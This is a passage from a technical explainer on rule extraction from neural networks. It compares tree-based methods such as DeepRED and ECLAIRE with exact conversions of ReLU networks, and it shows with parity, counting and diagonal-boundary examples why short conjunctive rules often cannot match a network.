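  - h2 ≤ 0.5: yes (7 inputs)
  - h2 > 0.5
    - h1 ≤ 0.8: no (2 inputs)
    - h1 > 0.8: yes (1 input)

The two branches that end in "yes" become the rules "h1 > 0.25 and h2 ≤ 0.5" and "h1 > 0.8 and h2 > 0.5". Each condition in these rules has a description in terms of the inputs.

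| Condition | When it holds |
|---|---|
| h1 > 0.25 | a and b, or a and c, or a and d, or b and c, or b and d |
| h2 ≤ 0.5 | not c, or not d |
| h1 > 0.8 | a and b |
| h2 > 0.5 | c and d |

The first rule combines five alternatives for h1 with two for h2, which makes ten candidates. Four are contradictory, such as "a and c and not c", so six remain. The second rule adds only "a and b and c and d". Three of the resulting seven rules contain both a and b, and together they cover every case in which a and b are 1, so they can be replaced by "a and b". This leaves the five exact rules from the first section. CRED's own output would be somewhat longer, because the branches of a tree never overlap and the rules therefore have extra conditions.

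C4.5 learns these trees from a table of recorded activations and answers, not directly from the weights, so the rules depend on which examples are in the table. Suppose the table lacks the two inputs where exactly one of a and b is 1 and both c and d are 1. On the other 14, the single condition "h1 > 0.25" separates yes from no. The tree stops there, and the rules leave out h2, even though h2 has a weight of −4 in the output. The rules match the network on all 14 inputs in the table but fail to match it on the two missing ones. All the tree-based methods below have the same weakness. SUBSET, which works from the weights alone, covers every input to a unit, provided the on/off assumption holds.

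### DeepRED and the cost of merging

CRED handles only one hidden layer. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED*, extended it to any number of layers. For each class, DeepRED works backwards from the output:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record the activation of every unit.
2. Grow a C4.5 tree that predicts the class from the last hidden layer, and turn its branches into rules.
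3. Take each distinct condition in those rules and mark every example by whether the condition holds. Then grow a tree that predicts this mark from the layer before.
4. Repeat step 3 until all the conditions concern the inputs.
5. Merge the rules, starting at the output. Replace each condition with the rules that describe it one layer further down, delete rules that contradict themselves and conditions that repeat, and move on to the next layer.

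A hidden unit that appears in none of the trees drops out, so DeepRED ignores parts of the network that the trees don't need.

Merging is the step that takes the most computation. If a rule has three conditions and four alternative rules describe each one, substitution has to combine every alternative for the first condition with every alternative for the second and third, which gives 4³ = 64 rules. If each alternative has three conditions of its own, the new rules have up to nine. The next layer can then turn each of the 64 rules into 4⁹ = 262,144, for a total of nearly 17 million. The exponent is the number of conditions, which grows with every layer. Deleting contradictions reduces the total, but often not by enough. Errors also build up, since each tree only approximates the condition it describes.

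Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five networks. They trained four of them and built the fifth, for XOR, by hand. They varied the size of the trees, the share of the training examples available for extraction, and the strength of input pruning. Pruning comes before extraction and removes inputs as long as the network's accuracy falls by no more than a set limit, either 5% or 10%. Each run was limited to 10 gigabytes of memory and 24 hours.

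| Network | Units per layer, from input to output | Runs | Finished | Out of memory | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (is a handwritten digit a 1?) | 784-10-5-2 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Letter recognition | 16-40-30-26 | 36 | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| Artificial task I | 5-10-5-2 | 36 | 11 | 24 | 1 |
| Artificial task II | 5-10-5-2 | 36 | 23 | 13 | 0 |
| XOR with eight inputs | 8-8-4-4-2-2-2 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

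Of the 141 runs, 65 (about 46%) hit one of the limits. Zilke traced all the memory failures to merging. One MNIST run extracted 275,104 rules but ran out of time while computing their fidelity.

Input pruning with the 5% limit gave shorter rules than no pruning wherever the researchers could compare the two. In eight of 13 cases, extraction succeeded only with pruning, and no MNIST run succeeded without it. Pruning didn't clearly reduce fidelity overall. On the first artificial task, the 10% limit gave the shortest rules and the highest fidelity, but on MNIST it removed too much and fidelity fell sharply.

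The researchers also compared DeepRED with a black-box tree, which C4.5 builds from the inputs and the network's predictions. In the first artificial task, the class depends partly on which of several features is larger. Decision trees handle this badly because each test compares one feature with a fixed number. DeepRED extracted four rules with 12 conditions and a fidelity of about 93%. A comparable black-box tree had 35 rules with 265 conditions and a fidelity of about 92%. The comparison is a little unfair because input pruning had removed two of the five features for DeepRED but not for the black-box tree. DeepRED's rules also omit the part of the original formula that involves those two features.

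The second artificial task replaces that part of the formula with a test on a single feature, which suits a decision tree. The black-box tree gave much shorter rules with higher fidelity on this task. Zilke and colleagues could only suggest that the network's inner structure had somehow interfered with DeepRED's rule extraction. On MNIST, the black-box tree reached a fidelity of about 94% with eight conditions, while DeepRED needed 120,426 to do the same.

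DeepRED's best result came on XOR, the task of deciding whether the number of ones among eight inputs is odd. It learned from 150 of the 256 possible inputs, and its rules matched the network on all the others. The black-box tree never did better than chance. DeepRED's rules were hardly readable, though, because expressing this task in conjunctive rules takes 128 rules with eight conditions each, or 1,024 conditions in total.

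DeepRED succeeds here because the network first compares the inputs in pairs, then compares the results in pairs, and so on. C4.5 can describe one pair as long as the examples include all four combinations of those two inputs, whatever the other six inputs are. Zilke shows that for a four-input version, four well-chosen examples out of 16 are enough. This is good evidence that hidden activations can contain information that is hard to recover from the answers alone. But the network had this structure by design, and a network that learned the task from data might solve it differently.

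On XOR, the rules' fidelity rose steadily with the number of examples, but on the letter task and the second artificial task it often fell, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

In *REM*, Shams, Dimanov and colleagues made DeepRED's approach more efficient. Their version, REM-D, uses C5.0, a faster successor to C4.5, and saves memory by substituting rules as soon as it extracts them. They applied it to networks that classify breast cancers from the activity of about 1,000 genes. For predicting whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors, the rules had an average fidelity of 92.6%, with a median of 103 rules and an extraction time of under two minutes. For distinguishing two types of tumour by their appearance under the microscope, fidelity was 88.4%, with a median of 137 rules. REM-D still merges condition by condition, so its worst-case running time remains exponential.

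### ECLAIRE

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) avoids this kind of merging. Its algorithm, ECLAIRE, handles each hidden layer separately. It first uses C5.0 to find rules that predict the network's output from the layer's activations, skipping any layers in between.

ECLAIRE then expresses these rules in terms of the inputs. For each rule, it labels every training example by whether the whole premise, meaning all the rule's conditions together, is true for that example. It runs C5.0 again to predict this label from the inputs. It adds every resulting rule that predicts "true" to the final set, with the original rule's class as the conclusion.

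In the example network, the premise "h1 > 0.25 and h2 ≤ 0.5" is true for seven inputs. ECLAIRE searches for rules that describe those seven inputs directly, and five rules are enough. DeepRED would describe the two conditions separately, combine the descriptions into ten candidate rules and discard four.

ECLAIRE pools the rules from all the layers. When several rules apply to the same input and give different classes, it takes a majority vote, although the network may compute nothing like a vote. An input that no rule covers gets a default class.

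Replacing whole premises changes how the rule set grows. If one premise leads to N₁ input rules and another to N₂, the final set has N₁ + N₂ rules. With C5.0, the running time grows at most in proportion to

d × N³ × m

where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of training examples and m the number of units in the largest layer. Doubling the number of layers therefore doubles this bound, while doubling the number of examples multiplies it by eight. ECLAIRE can also process the layers in parallel, because none of them has to wait for another.

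Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with REM-D, a version of DeepRED that uses C5.0, and a black-box C5.0 tree. The XOR task has ten features, only two of which matter. MAGIC and MiniBooNE are tasks from particle physics, and the last task is to recognize all 26 letters. Each cell gives the average fidelity, number of rules and running time in seconds.

| Task | ECLAIRE | REM-D | DeepRED | Black-box tree |
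|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 91.4%; 87; 4 | 88.2%; 3,337; 116 | 88.1%; 9,150; 391 | 53.0%; 1; 0.2 |
| Breast cancer, receptors | 94.7%; 48; 61 | 92.3%; 1,573; 155 | 92.3%; 4,141; 329 | 93.0%; 22; 21 |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 89.4%; 30; 54 | 89.4%; 71; 129 | 89.3%; 599; 523 | 89.3%; 13; 17 |
| MAGIC | 87.4%; 396; 58 | 81.1%; 3,617; 356 | 81.0%; 5,143; 708 | 85.4%; 58; 3 |
| MiniBooNE | 94.6%; 1,485; 2,931 | 87.3%; 1,183; 2,981 | 86.4%; 263; 3,983 | 94.1%; 151; 87 |
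| 26 letters | 55.7%; 1,219; 473 | 4.0%; 13,144; 1,577 | 4.1%; 16,203; 2,849 | 60.3%; 468; 5 |

ECLAIRE clearly performed better than REM-D and DeepRED, the other two methods that use the network's internals. It had the highest fidelity on five tasks and tied for the highest on the sixth. It was also the fastest on every task, though only by a small margin on MiniBooNE. It produced far fewer rules on every task except MiniBooNE, where REM-D and DeepRED could finish within the six-hour limit only with very small trees. On XOR, ECLAIRE's rules rarely tested any of the eight irrelevant features, while many of the rules from REM-D and DeepRED did.

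The comparison with the black-box tree is less impressive, because ECLAIRE was far ahead only on XOR. On the next four tasks, it gained at most two percentage points of fidelity and needed two to ten times as many rules. It did better on tumour type than the fidelity figures suggest, because about 91% of the patients belong to one class, which makes high fidelity easy to reach. A fairer measure for such data is the AUC, which shows how well the rules rank one class above the other, where 50% is chance. ECLAIRE had an AUC of 77.4% and the black-box tree 72.5%.

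With 26 classes, all the methods did poorly. REM-D and DeepRED did no better than guessing, and ECLAIRE did worse than the black-box tree. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that with so many classes each premise is true for only a few examples, and that decision trees learn poorly from such imbalanced data. When they gave ECLAIRE the input features as an additional layer, which amounts to adding a black-box tree's rules to the pool, its fidelity rose to 64.7%.

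ECLAIRE was also more stable. When the researchers repeated each extraction on five different splits of the data, the number of rules on XOR had a standard deviation of 16 for ECLAIRE and about 16,000 for DeepRED. They explain that a small change in the data can change the size of each tree, and condition-by-condition merging multiplies those changes together. Using half the training examples roughly halved ECLAIRE's running time and number of rules, and lowered its fidelity by less than half a percentage point. Its main drawback is that the minimum number of examples per branch needs careful tuning for each task. The table shows each method at its best setting.

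### Keeping the layers separate

The 2026 system *xDNN(ASP)* builds trees layer by layer, as DeepRED does, but doesn't merge them. It writes the rules for each layer as part of a logic program. For a given input, a solver works out which conditions hold in the first hidden layer, then which hold in the next, and finally which class follows. The program grows in proportion to the size of the network.

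For example, a small network trained on two-input XOR has hidden layers of four and two units, and the program extracted from it has six rules. The answer is 0 if the activation of one particular unit in the second hidden layer is at or below −0.37. That condition holds if the activation of a certain unit in the first hidden layer is at or below 0.22, which happens when both inputs are 0, or above 0.75, which happens when both are 1. In all other cases, the answer is 1.

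The program lets a reader see which hidden units take part in a decision. DeepRED finds the same kind of information but discards it when it merges the rules. For a large network, though, the program may be too long to read, so it is more useful for analysis by computer.

The developers compared their system with ECLAIRE, REM-D and DeepRED on the ten-feature XOR task, using five network designs with one hidden layer each. The networks were between 95.1% and 96.3% accurate. The logic programs were between 92.6% and 94% accurate and beat the other three methods on every design. On one design, ECLAIRE's accuracy ranged from 99.5% on one split of the data to about 65% on another, while the logic programs had a lower peak but varied less. This is hard to reconcile with the stability that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reported, although they used a network with three hidden layers. Networks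 with one hidden layer are also a weak test of the developers' system, because its main claimed advantage is that it avoids merging across many layers.

*xDNN(ASP)* defines fidelity as the program's accuracy divided by the network's, which doesn't measure how often the two agree. In the best design, the program is 94% accurate and the network 96.3%, so the ratio is about 98%. But the two could agree on anywhere from 90.3% to 97.7% of inputs, depending on whether they make their mistakes on the same ones.

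The gap was wider on a harder version of the task, in which three features matter instead of two. The networks were still more than 90% accurate, but the programs reached only 81% to 83%. A decision tree trained directly on the data was 52.3% accurate, which is close to chance.

The developers counted how often each hidden unit appeared in the program's rules and found that a small subset of the 128 units accounted for most of the appearances. They then trained a network with only ten hidden units. This network was 92.1% accurate and its program 82.8%, compared with 91.9% and 83.4% for the original network and its program.

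## Converting a network into rules exactly

The tree-based methods learn a network's behaviour from recorded activations, so they only approximate it. If the hidden units are ReLUs, the weights alone determine what the network computes in each part of its input space. Rules derived from the weights can therefore match the network on every input.

### One linear function for each on/off pattern

A ReLU unit is on when its pre-activation is positive and off otherwise. An off unit outputs zero, and an on unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias. If we fix which units are on, the network's output is a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

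*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) illustrates this with a network that uses a tomato's colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big) to predict whether it is ripe. Each of the five values has its own input, which is 1 if the value applies and 0 if it doesn't.

- n1 = ReLU(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)
- n2 = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)
- the tomato is ripe if n1 + n2 − 1 is above 0

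Every tomato has exactly one colour and one size, so two numbers are enough to describe it. Let r be 1 for red and 0 for yellow, and let m be 1 for medium or big and 0 for small. The hidden units then simplify to

- n1 = ReLU(3r + m − 3)
- n2 = ReLU(r + m − 1)

Two units have four on/off patterns. To see the general case, suppose r and m could take any value from 0 to 1.

| n1 | n2 | When the pattern occurs | n1 + n2 − 1 | Answer |
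|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 3r + m ≤ 3 and r + m ≤ 1 | −1 | not ripe |
| off | on | 3r + m ≤ 3 and r + m > 1 | r + m − 2 | not ripe, because r + m is never above 2 |
| on | off | never | – | – |
| on | on | 3r + m > 3 and r + m > 1 | 4r + 2m − 5 | ripe if 4r + 2m > 5 |

Each pattern gives an oblique rule, with one inequality per hidden unit to specify when the pattern occurs and one more to determine the answer. Only the last row can produce the answer "ripe". For real tomatoes, r and m are each 0 or 1, and only tomatoes that are red and either medium or big satisfy that row's inequalities.

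### How many patterns can occur

The part of the input space where one pattern holds is called a linear region, and the number of regions determines how many rules an exact conversion needs. A network with H hidden units has at most 2ᴴ patterns, but some never occur, such as "n1 on, n2 off" above.

For one hidden layer, geometry gives a tighter limit. Each unit switches on along a straight boundary, which is a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane in general. Three lines divide a sheet of paper into at most seven regions, not eight. A new line that crosses m earlier lines consists of m + 1 pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. *A Framework for the construction of upper bounds* (2018) uses the same argument in any number of dimensions, where each new hyperplane adds as many regions as it cuts in two. For H units and d inputs, the result is

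number of regions ≤ C(H, 0) + C(H, 1) + … + C(H, d)

where C(H, i), or "H choose i", is the number of ways to pick i of the H units. The formula comes from a theorem that Zaslavsky proved in 1975, and *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) applied it to neural networks. For 20 units and 5 inputs, it gives

1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 + 15,504 = 21,700

That is about 2% of the 1,048,576 conceivable patterns. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) notes that a network reaches this maximum if its hyperplanes are in general position, which roughly means that no two are parallel and no more than five pass through any one point. With 100 units and the same 5 inputs, the limit rises to about 79 million. If there are at least as many inputs as units, the formula gives 2ᴴ, so geometry doesn't lower the limit.

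A particular network may have far fewer regions than the limit, but counting them is difficult. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that counting them exactly is #P-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

### A decision tree with one test per unit

Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, turn the patterns into a decision tree. Their algorithm, EC-DT, works as follows:

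1. Test whether the first hidden unit's pre-activation is above 0, and make a branch for each outcome. Test the second unit on both branches, and so on through the layer.
2. On each branch, set the outgoing weights of the off units to zero and multiply the remaining weights through. This expresses every unit of the next layer as a linear function of the inputs. Test those units in the same way.
3. At the end of each branch, calculate the linear function for the output.
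4. Read each path as a rule and delete it if its inequalities contradict each other.

For the tomato network, the hidden units give four paths, one of which is contradictory.

Nguyen and colleagues tested EC-DT on networks with two hidden layers of five units each, training 100 networks for most tasks. EC-DT's trees matched the networks on 100% of test cases. The table compares these trees with trees that C5 learned from the inputs and the networks' outputs. In the last task, a simulated dog has to drive sheep towards a target.

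| Task | C5: fidelity | C5: rules | C5: conditions per rule | EC-DT: rules | EC-DT: conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a room occupied? | 99.95% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 11 |
| Is a point outside a circle? | 97.5% | 38.7 | 1.9 | 13.4 | 11 |
| Is a colour human skin? | 91.9% | 48.3 | 2.6 | 28.9 | 11 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 84.9% | 86.4 | 6.7 | 109.9 | 11 |
| Driving sheep | 92.7% | 1,098 | 5.3 | 282 | 9 |

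The exact tree has fewer rules than the approximate one on three of these five tasks. C5 needs many small steps to approximate a slanted or curved boundary, while an oblique condition follows a slanted one directly. The exact tree has little advantage on the room task, where the classes are easy to separate and two or three short C5 rules give almost perfect fidelity. The EC-DT counts are for pruned trees, and a tree that covered every possible input might be larger.

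The rules are hard to read. One of C5's rules for skin requires a blue value above 92, a green value of at most 157 and a red value above 231. A corresponding EC-DT rule has 11 inequalities, each with a weighted sum of all three colours, starting with −0.47·blue + 1.51·green + 0.04·red > −5.23. Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing such rules instead of reading them, by fixing the red value and shading the region of blue and green values that a rule covers.

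EC-DT also runs out of memory quickly, since every additional unit can double the tree. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by building only the branches that occur in a given dataset. Its algorithm, RENTT, converted networks with hidden layers of 8 and 4 units for most tasks, and one with layers of 64 and 32 units for predicting forest types. The larger network's 96 hidden units have about 8 × 10²⁸ conceivable activation patterns, so the full tree would be too large to build.

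In tests by Monke and colleagues, RENTT's memory use grew a little more slowly than the square of the number of hidden units. From this, they estimate that 10,000 units would take between 31 and 630 gigabytes, but they didn't convert a network of that size. The saving also means that the tree is exact only for the patterns in the data, because it has no branch for an input with a new pattern. One can add the branch when such an input appears, but must keep the original network to calculate it.

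### NN2Rules and categorical features

Oblique conditions are unavoidable when features can take any value. But when each feature has only a few possible values, an inequality can be replaced by the combinations of values that satisfy it, each of which is an ordinary conjunctive rule. Lal and Mithal's NN2Rules algorithm does this one layer at a time.

For n1 in the tomato network, the colour weights are 4 for red and 1 for yellow, and the size weights are 1, 2 and 2. NN2Rules subtracts the smallest weight of each feature and adds it to the bias. This leaves 3 and 0 for colour, 0, 1 and 1 for size, and a bias of −3. No weight is now negative, so the sum of the weights chosen so far is a lower bound on the total, whatever values the other features take. As in SUBSET, NN2Rules then searches for combinations whose sum exceeds the threshold, which is now 3. Red alone contributes exactly 3, which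 isn't enough, but red with medium or big makes 4. For n2, the same calculation leaves 1 and 0 for colour, 0, 1 and 1 for size, and a bias of −1, and again only red with medium or big is enough.

SUBSET would now record both units as on and discard their values. NN2Rules attaches to each rule the linear function that the unit computes when the rule applies. For a big red tomato, n1 and n2 are both 1, so the output sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The complete result is two rules:

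- if red and medium, then ripe
- if red and big, then ripe

Combining the rules of many units could produce an enormous number of candidates, as in DeepRED. NN2Rules limits this by always listing features in the same order and never skipping one. Two rules are then compatible only if the shorter one is the beginning of the longer one, which is quick to check in a sorted list. The drawback is that a simple rule may be split into several longer ones. If color came first and size second, but only size mattered, the rule "if big" would have to be written as "if red and big" and "if yellow and big".

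Lal and Mithal report 100% fidelity, which depends on two conditions. First, the network's inputs have to be categorical, so they divided each numerical feature into three bins and trained the network on the bins. For a network trained on the original numbers, binning would be an approximation. Second, the hidden units have to be ReLUs. NN2Rules also accepts sigmoid hidden units, but it first replaces them with step functions, so the rules are exact only for the altered network. On the example network, this replacement gives the same rule as SUBSET, and that rule matches the original network on only 10 of 16 inputs. A sigmoid at the output doesn't make the rules less exact, because σ(z) is above 0.5 exactly when z is above 0.

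Lal and Mithal tested NN2Rules on four datasets, using networks with hidden layers of six and three units. They listed the rules for "yes" and gave every other input a "no". They then kept only the rules that applied to at least one training example.

| Dataset | Possible inputs | All rules | Rules kept | Fidelity of kept rules | Fidelity where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
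| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

Nine hidden units are thus enough to produce 12,802 rules. The training data for Adult Income contain only 1,793 different positive cases, so the exact list is seven times as long as a list with one rule for each case. Most of its rules concern people who don't appear in the data, and dropping these rules lowers fidelity by less than one percentage point.

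On Nursery and Cars, the trimming removed few rules, but the remaining rules reproduced only about half of the network's errors, a much greater loss than on inputs the network classified correctly. A simplified version of TREPAN reproduced 87.5% of the errors on Nursery and 38.5% on Cars, so neither approach was reliably better. These percentages are consistent with about 32 errors on Nursery and 13 on Cars, too few for firm conclusions. Still, someone who wants to find out why a network makes mistakes has good reason to keep the full list of rules.

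Exact formulas also exist for continuous inputs. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) uses a logic in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. In this logic, "x and y" has the value max(0, x + y − 1), which is what a ReLU unit with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes. The unit n2 is therefore the formula "r and m". The larger weight in n1 makes it "r and r and r and m". The repetition matters because "r and r" is less true than r unless r is 0 or 1. Zhang and Bölcskei prove that such formulas exist for ReLU networks of any depth with outputs between 0 and 1, under a mild technical condition. They also prove that two of these networks compute the same function exactly when one formula can be turned into the other using the logic's axioms. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks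 with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) does the reverse, compiling a learned logic circuit into a network.

### Validity interval analysis

One can also prove individual rules about a network without converting all of it. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* introduced validity interval analysis, which does this for networks of sigmoid units without rounding their activations. The method gives every unit an interval that its activation must lie in. To check a rule, it assumes that the rule's condition is true and its conclusion false, then narrows the intervals until they contradict each other or stop changing.

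Take the rule "if a and b, then yes" for the example network. The starting assumption is that a and b are 1, c and d are anywhere from 0 to 1, and the output sum is at most 0. The forward phase works from the inputs to the output:

- The pre-activation of h1 lies between 2 and 5, so h1 lies between 0.881 and 0.993.
- The pre-activation of h2 lies between −6 and 2, so h2 lies between 0.002 and 0.881.
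- The output sum is at least 6 × 0.881 − 4 × 0.881 − 1.5, or about 0.26.

This contradicts the assumption that the sum is at most 0, so the rule is true. The proof also covers fractional values of c and d.

If the constant in the output sum were −2 instead of −1.5, the forward phase would give a minimum of −0.24, which is too low to prove the rule. The backward phase then works from the output towards the inputs. For the sum to be 0 or less, h2 would have to be at least 0.82 and h1 at most 0.92. The first condition requires c + d to be at least 1.88, and the second requires it to be at most 0.30. These can't both be true, so the rule holds for this network as well.

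In larger networks, the limits are computed by linear programming, which finds the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. The sigmoid is nonlinear but always increasing, so an interval for a unit's activation corresponds to an interval for its pre-activation. All the constraints between two neighbouring layers are therefore linear.

Each step removes only values that are impossible under the assumption. If no values are left, no input can meet the condition and get a different answer, so the rule is proved. But if the intervals stop changing without a contradiction, the rule may be false or the intervals may be too wide to prove it.

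For example, suppose x and y lie between 0 and 1, three ReLU units compute x, y and x + y, and the output is the first plus the second minus the third. The output is always 0, so the claim that it never exceeds 0.1 is true. However, the intervals show only that the first two units lie between 0 and 1 and the third between 0 and 2, not that the third is the sum of the other two. They therefore allow the impossible combination of 1, 1 and 0, which gives an output of 2. The backward phase lowers the third unit's upper limit to 1.9 but can't narrow anything else. Thrun attributes such failures to analyzing each layer separately. A complete check would avoid them, but Wurm shows that checking rules is computationally hard in general.

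Thrun tested the method on a network with five hidden units that had learned the geometry of a robot arm with five joints. Some joint angles would make the arm hit its table, and the rules had to identify the safe positions. The search started from a random position and widened the allowed range of each angle as long as the analysis could still confirm the rule. One rule classified the arm as safe whenever the second joint was at 90.5° or less and the third at 27.3° or less, whatever the other three angles were. It covered 17.1% of all positions.

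| Rules extracted | Share of positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Each rule describes a box, but the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, so no finite number of boxes can fill the space up to it. Each new rule close to the boundary covers very little space.

Rules can also be extracted from data first and proved afterwards. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that uses decision trees to learn rules about which hidden units are on or off. The user can then choose a class and submit its rules for proof.

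### When an exact rule set is worth having

A list of 12,802 rules, or of 282 rules with nine inequalities each, is too long for a person to read. Monke and colleagues call their own trees too complex to understand, and Thrun wondered whether every network has a set of rules that is both compact and accurate, writing that "Neural networks are their own best description". A short approximate list is usually better for giving a person an overview.

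An exact rule set is more useful to someone with a question about a particular case. Each input follows only one path through an exact tree, and the linear function at the end of that path shows how much each feature counts for that input. The inequalities along the path show how far the input would have to move before the network switched to a different linear function. RENTT also records how many examples reach each branch, so a developer can see which parts of the input space the network has hardly been trained on.

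Exact rules can also be used to test other explanation methods. Monke and colleagues trained a small network to compute the absolute value of a number. Their tree gave the correct slopes, −1 below zero and 1 above. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around one case, produced flat steps or a smooth curve, depending on its settings. On classification tasks, LIME and two similar methods differed from the exact values by more than 1,600% on average. Part of that gap comes from the methods' different baselines, so the figure overstates their error.

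For safety, even an incomplete set of proved rules may be enough. An operator could let Thrun's robot arm move only to positions that a confirmed "safe" rule covers. This would rule out some safe positions, but it would also exclude every position that the network classifies as unsafe. The proof covers only the network, though, so if the network has learned the arm's geometry slightly wrong, the arm can still hit the table.

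## Why feature interactions and non-linearity make short rules inaccurate

NN2Rules needed 12,802 rules to reproduce a network with nine hidden units. A better method might find a shorter list, but some functions have no short list of conjunctive rules. If a network computes one of these functions, any short list of rules for it must be wrong on some inputs.

### How features come to interact

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In the example network, d can count for or against a yes. When a is on and b is off, turning d on raises the output sum by 1.08 if c is off but lowers it by 0.93 if c is on, and either change flips the answer.

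Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, define interactions for any number of features. A set of features interacts in a function f unless f equals a sum of functions that each ignore at least one feature in the set. For c and d, that sum would be

f = (a function that ignores c) + (a function that ignores d)

If such a sum existed, turning d on would change f by the same amount whether c was on or off. The changes above are 1.08 and −0.93, so c and d interact.

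The weighted sums alone can't produce this effect, because turning d on always adds 4 to the pre-activation of h2. But the sigmoid is flat at first and then steep, so the step from −6 to −2 when c is off raises h2 by 0.12, and the step from −2 to 2 when c is on raises it by 0.76. Multiplied by the outgoing weight of −4, this difference lowers the effect of d by 2.58 when c is on. The same mechanism in h1 adds back 0.57. The total, −2.01, is the difference between the two changes.

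Tsang and colleagues prove that features can interact in the output sum only if they feed into a common hidden unit, directly or through earlier layers. A unit with many non-zero weights can therefore create very many interactions. The four inputs to h1 form 11 sets of two or more features that might interact. Networks can also contain interactions that their task doesn't require, because they may use shared hidden units to represent the separate effects of single features. To discourage this, Tsang and colleagues trained some of their networks with a small additional network for each feature.

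Interactions lengthen conjunctive rules because a rule can't use d correctly without also testing the features that determine what d does.

### Parity

In the parity task, the answer is yes if the number of ones among n binary inputs is odd, so every feature interacts with all the others. If a conjunctive rule for "yes" doesn't test one of the features, flipping that feature in an input that the rule classifies correctly makes the number of ones even. The rule still applies, but it is now wrong. A correct rule therefore has to test all n features, so it covers only one input. Half of the 2ⁿ inputs have an odd number of ones, so parity needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules with n conditions each.

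That makes 128 rules for eight features, the number in the XOR task on which DeepRED did so well, and 524,288 for 20. No function of n binary features needs more than 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules, because the possible inputs form 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs that differ only in the last feature, and one rule is enough for each pair, whether the answer is yes for both inputs or only one.

An MLP can compute the parity of n inputs with n hidden units. The first unit switches on when at least one input is on, the second when at least two are, and so on. The output adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. For 20 inputs, this takes 420 weights, so the length of the rule list has little to do with the size of the network.

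Allowing some errors shortens the list of rules for parity, but the list stays long even when many answers are wrong. Yang and Tan (2020), in *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form*, describe an approximation that splits the features into two halves and answers yes if either half contains an odd number of ones. The answer is wrong only when both halves contain an odd number of ones, because the total is then even. This happens on a quarter of inputs, so the approximation agrees with parity on 75% of them. For 20 features, it needs 1,024 rules with ten conditions each. Yang and Tan also cite a proof that 99% agreement requires at least 2^(n/16) rules for n features, so the number still grows exponentially.

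The example network contains a small parity task. When exactly one of a and b is on, the answer is yes if exactly one of c and d is on. Each rule in the exact list that contains "c and not d" therefore has a counterpart that contains "d and not c".

### Counting

Rule lists can become long even when no feature's effect changes direction. In the rule "yes if at least 10 of 20 features are on", turning a feature on can never change a yes to a no. But it changes a no to a yes only if exactly nine of the other features are on, so its effect depends on all of them.

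A correct conjunctive rule for this task must require at least ten features to be on. If it required only nine, an input with just those nine on would satisfy it and wrongly get a yes. The only correct rules that cover an input with exactly ten features on are those that require exactly those ten to be on, so each of the C(20, 10) = 184,756 such inputs needs its own rule. Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, gives the general result that an M-of-N rule is equivalent to C(N, M) conjunctive rules with M conditions each. Here, a single 10-of-20 rule replaces conjunctive rules with 1,847,560 conditions in total.

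"At least half of n features are on" is easier to approximate with rules than parity. Yang and Tan prove that, for a fixed error rate, the number of rules needed grows exponentially with the square root of n instead of with n. Their construction draws rules at random, each requiring a small set of features to be on. An input with many features on will probably satisfy at least one rule, while an input with few on will probably satisfy none. The mistakes are concentrated on inputs with about half the features on, where the network's decision is also close.

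### Slanted boundaries

Even a simple comparison between two continuous features can make rules inaccurate. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, with all pairs equally likely, and the answer is yes if x₁ is greater than x₂. The boundary is the diagonal of a square, but conditions on single features produce only horizontal and vertical boundaries, so the rules have to approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

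Divide the x₁ axis into k strips of equal width. In each strip, answer yes if x₂ is below the strip's midpoint. This takes one rule per strip:

if x₁ > (i − 1)/k and x₂ < (i − ½)/k, then yes (for i = 1, …, k)

In every strip, the step and the diagonal enclose two small triangles on which the rules are wrong. Each triangle has two sides of length 1/(2k), so its area is 1/(8k²). There are 2k triangles, and the total error is

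2k × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k)

Agreement of 99% therefore takes 25 rules, and 99.9% takes 250. Steps of unequal width reduce the error slightly, to 1/(4k + 2) at best, but 99% still takes 25 rules. A single oblique rule, "if x₁ − x₂ > 0, then yes", is exact.

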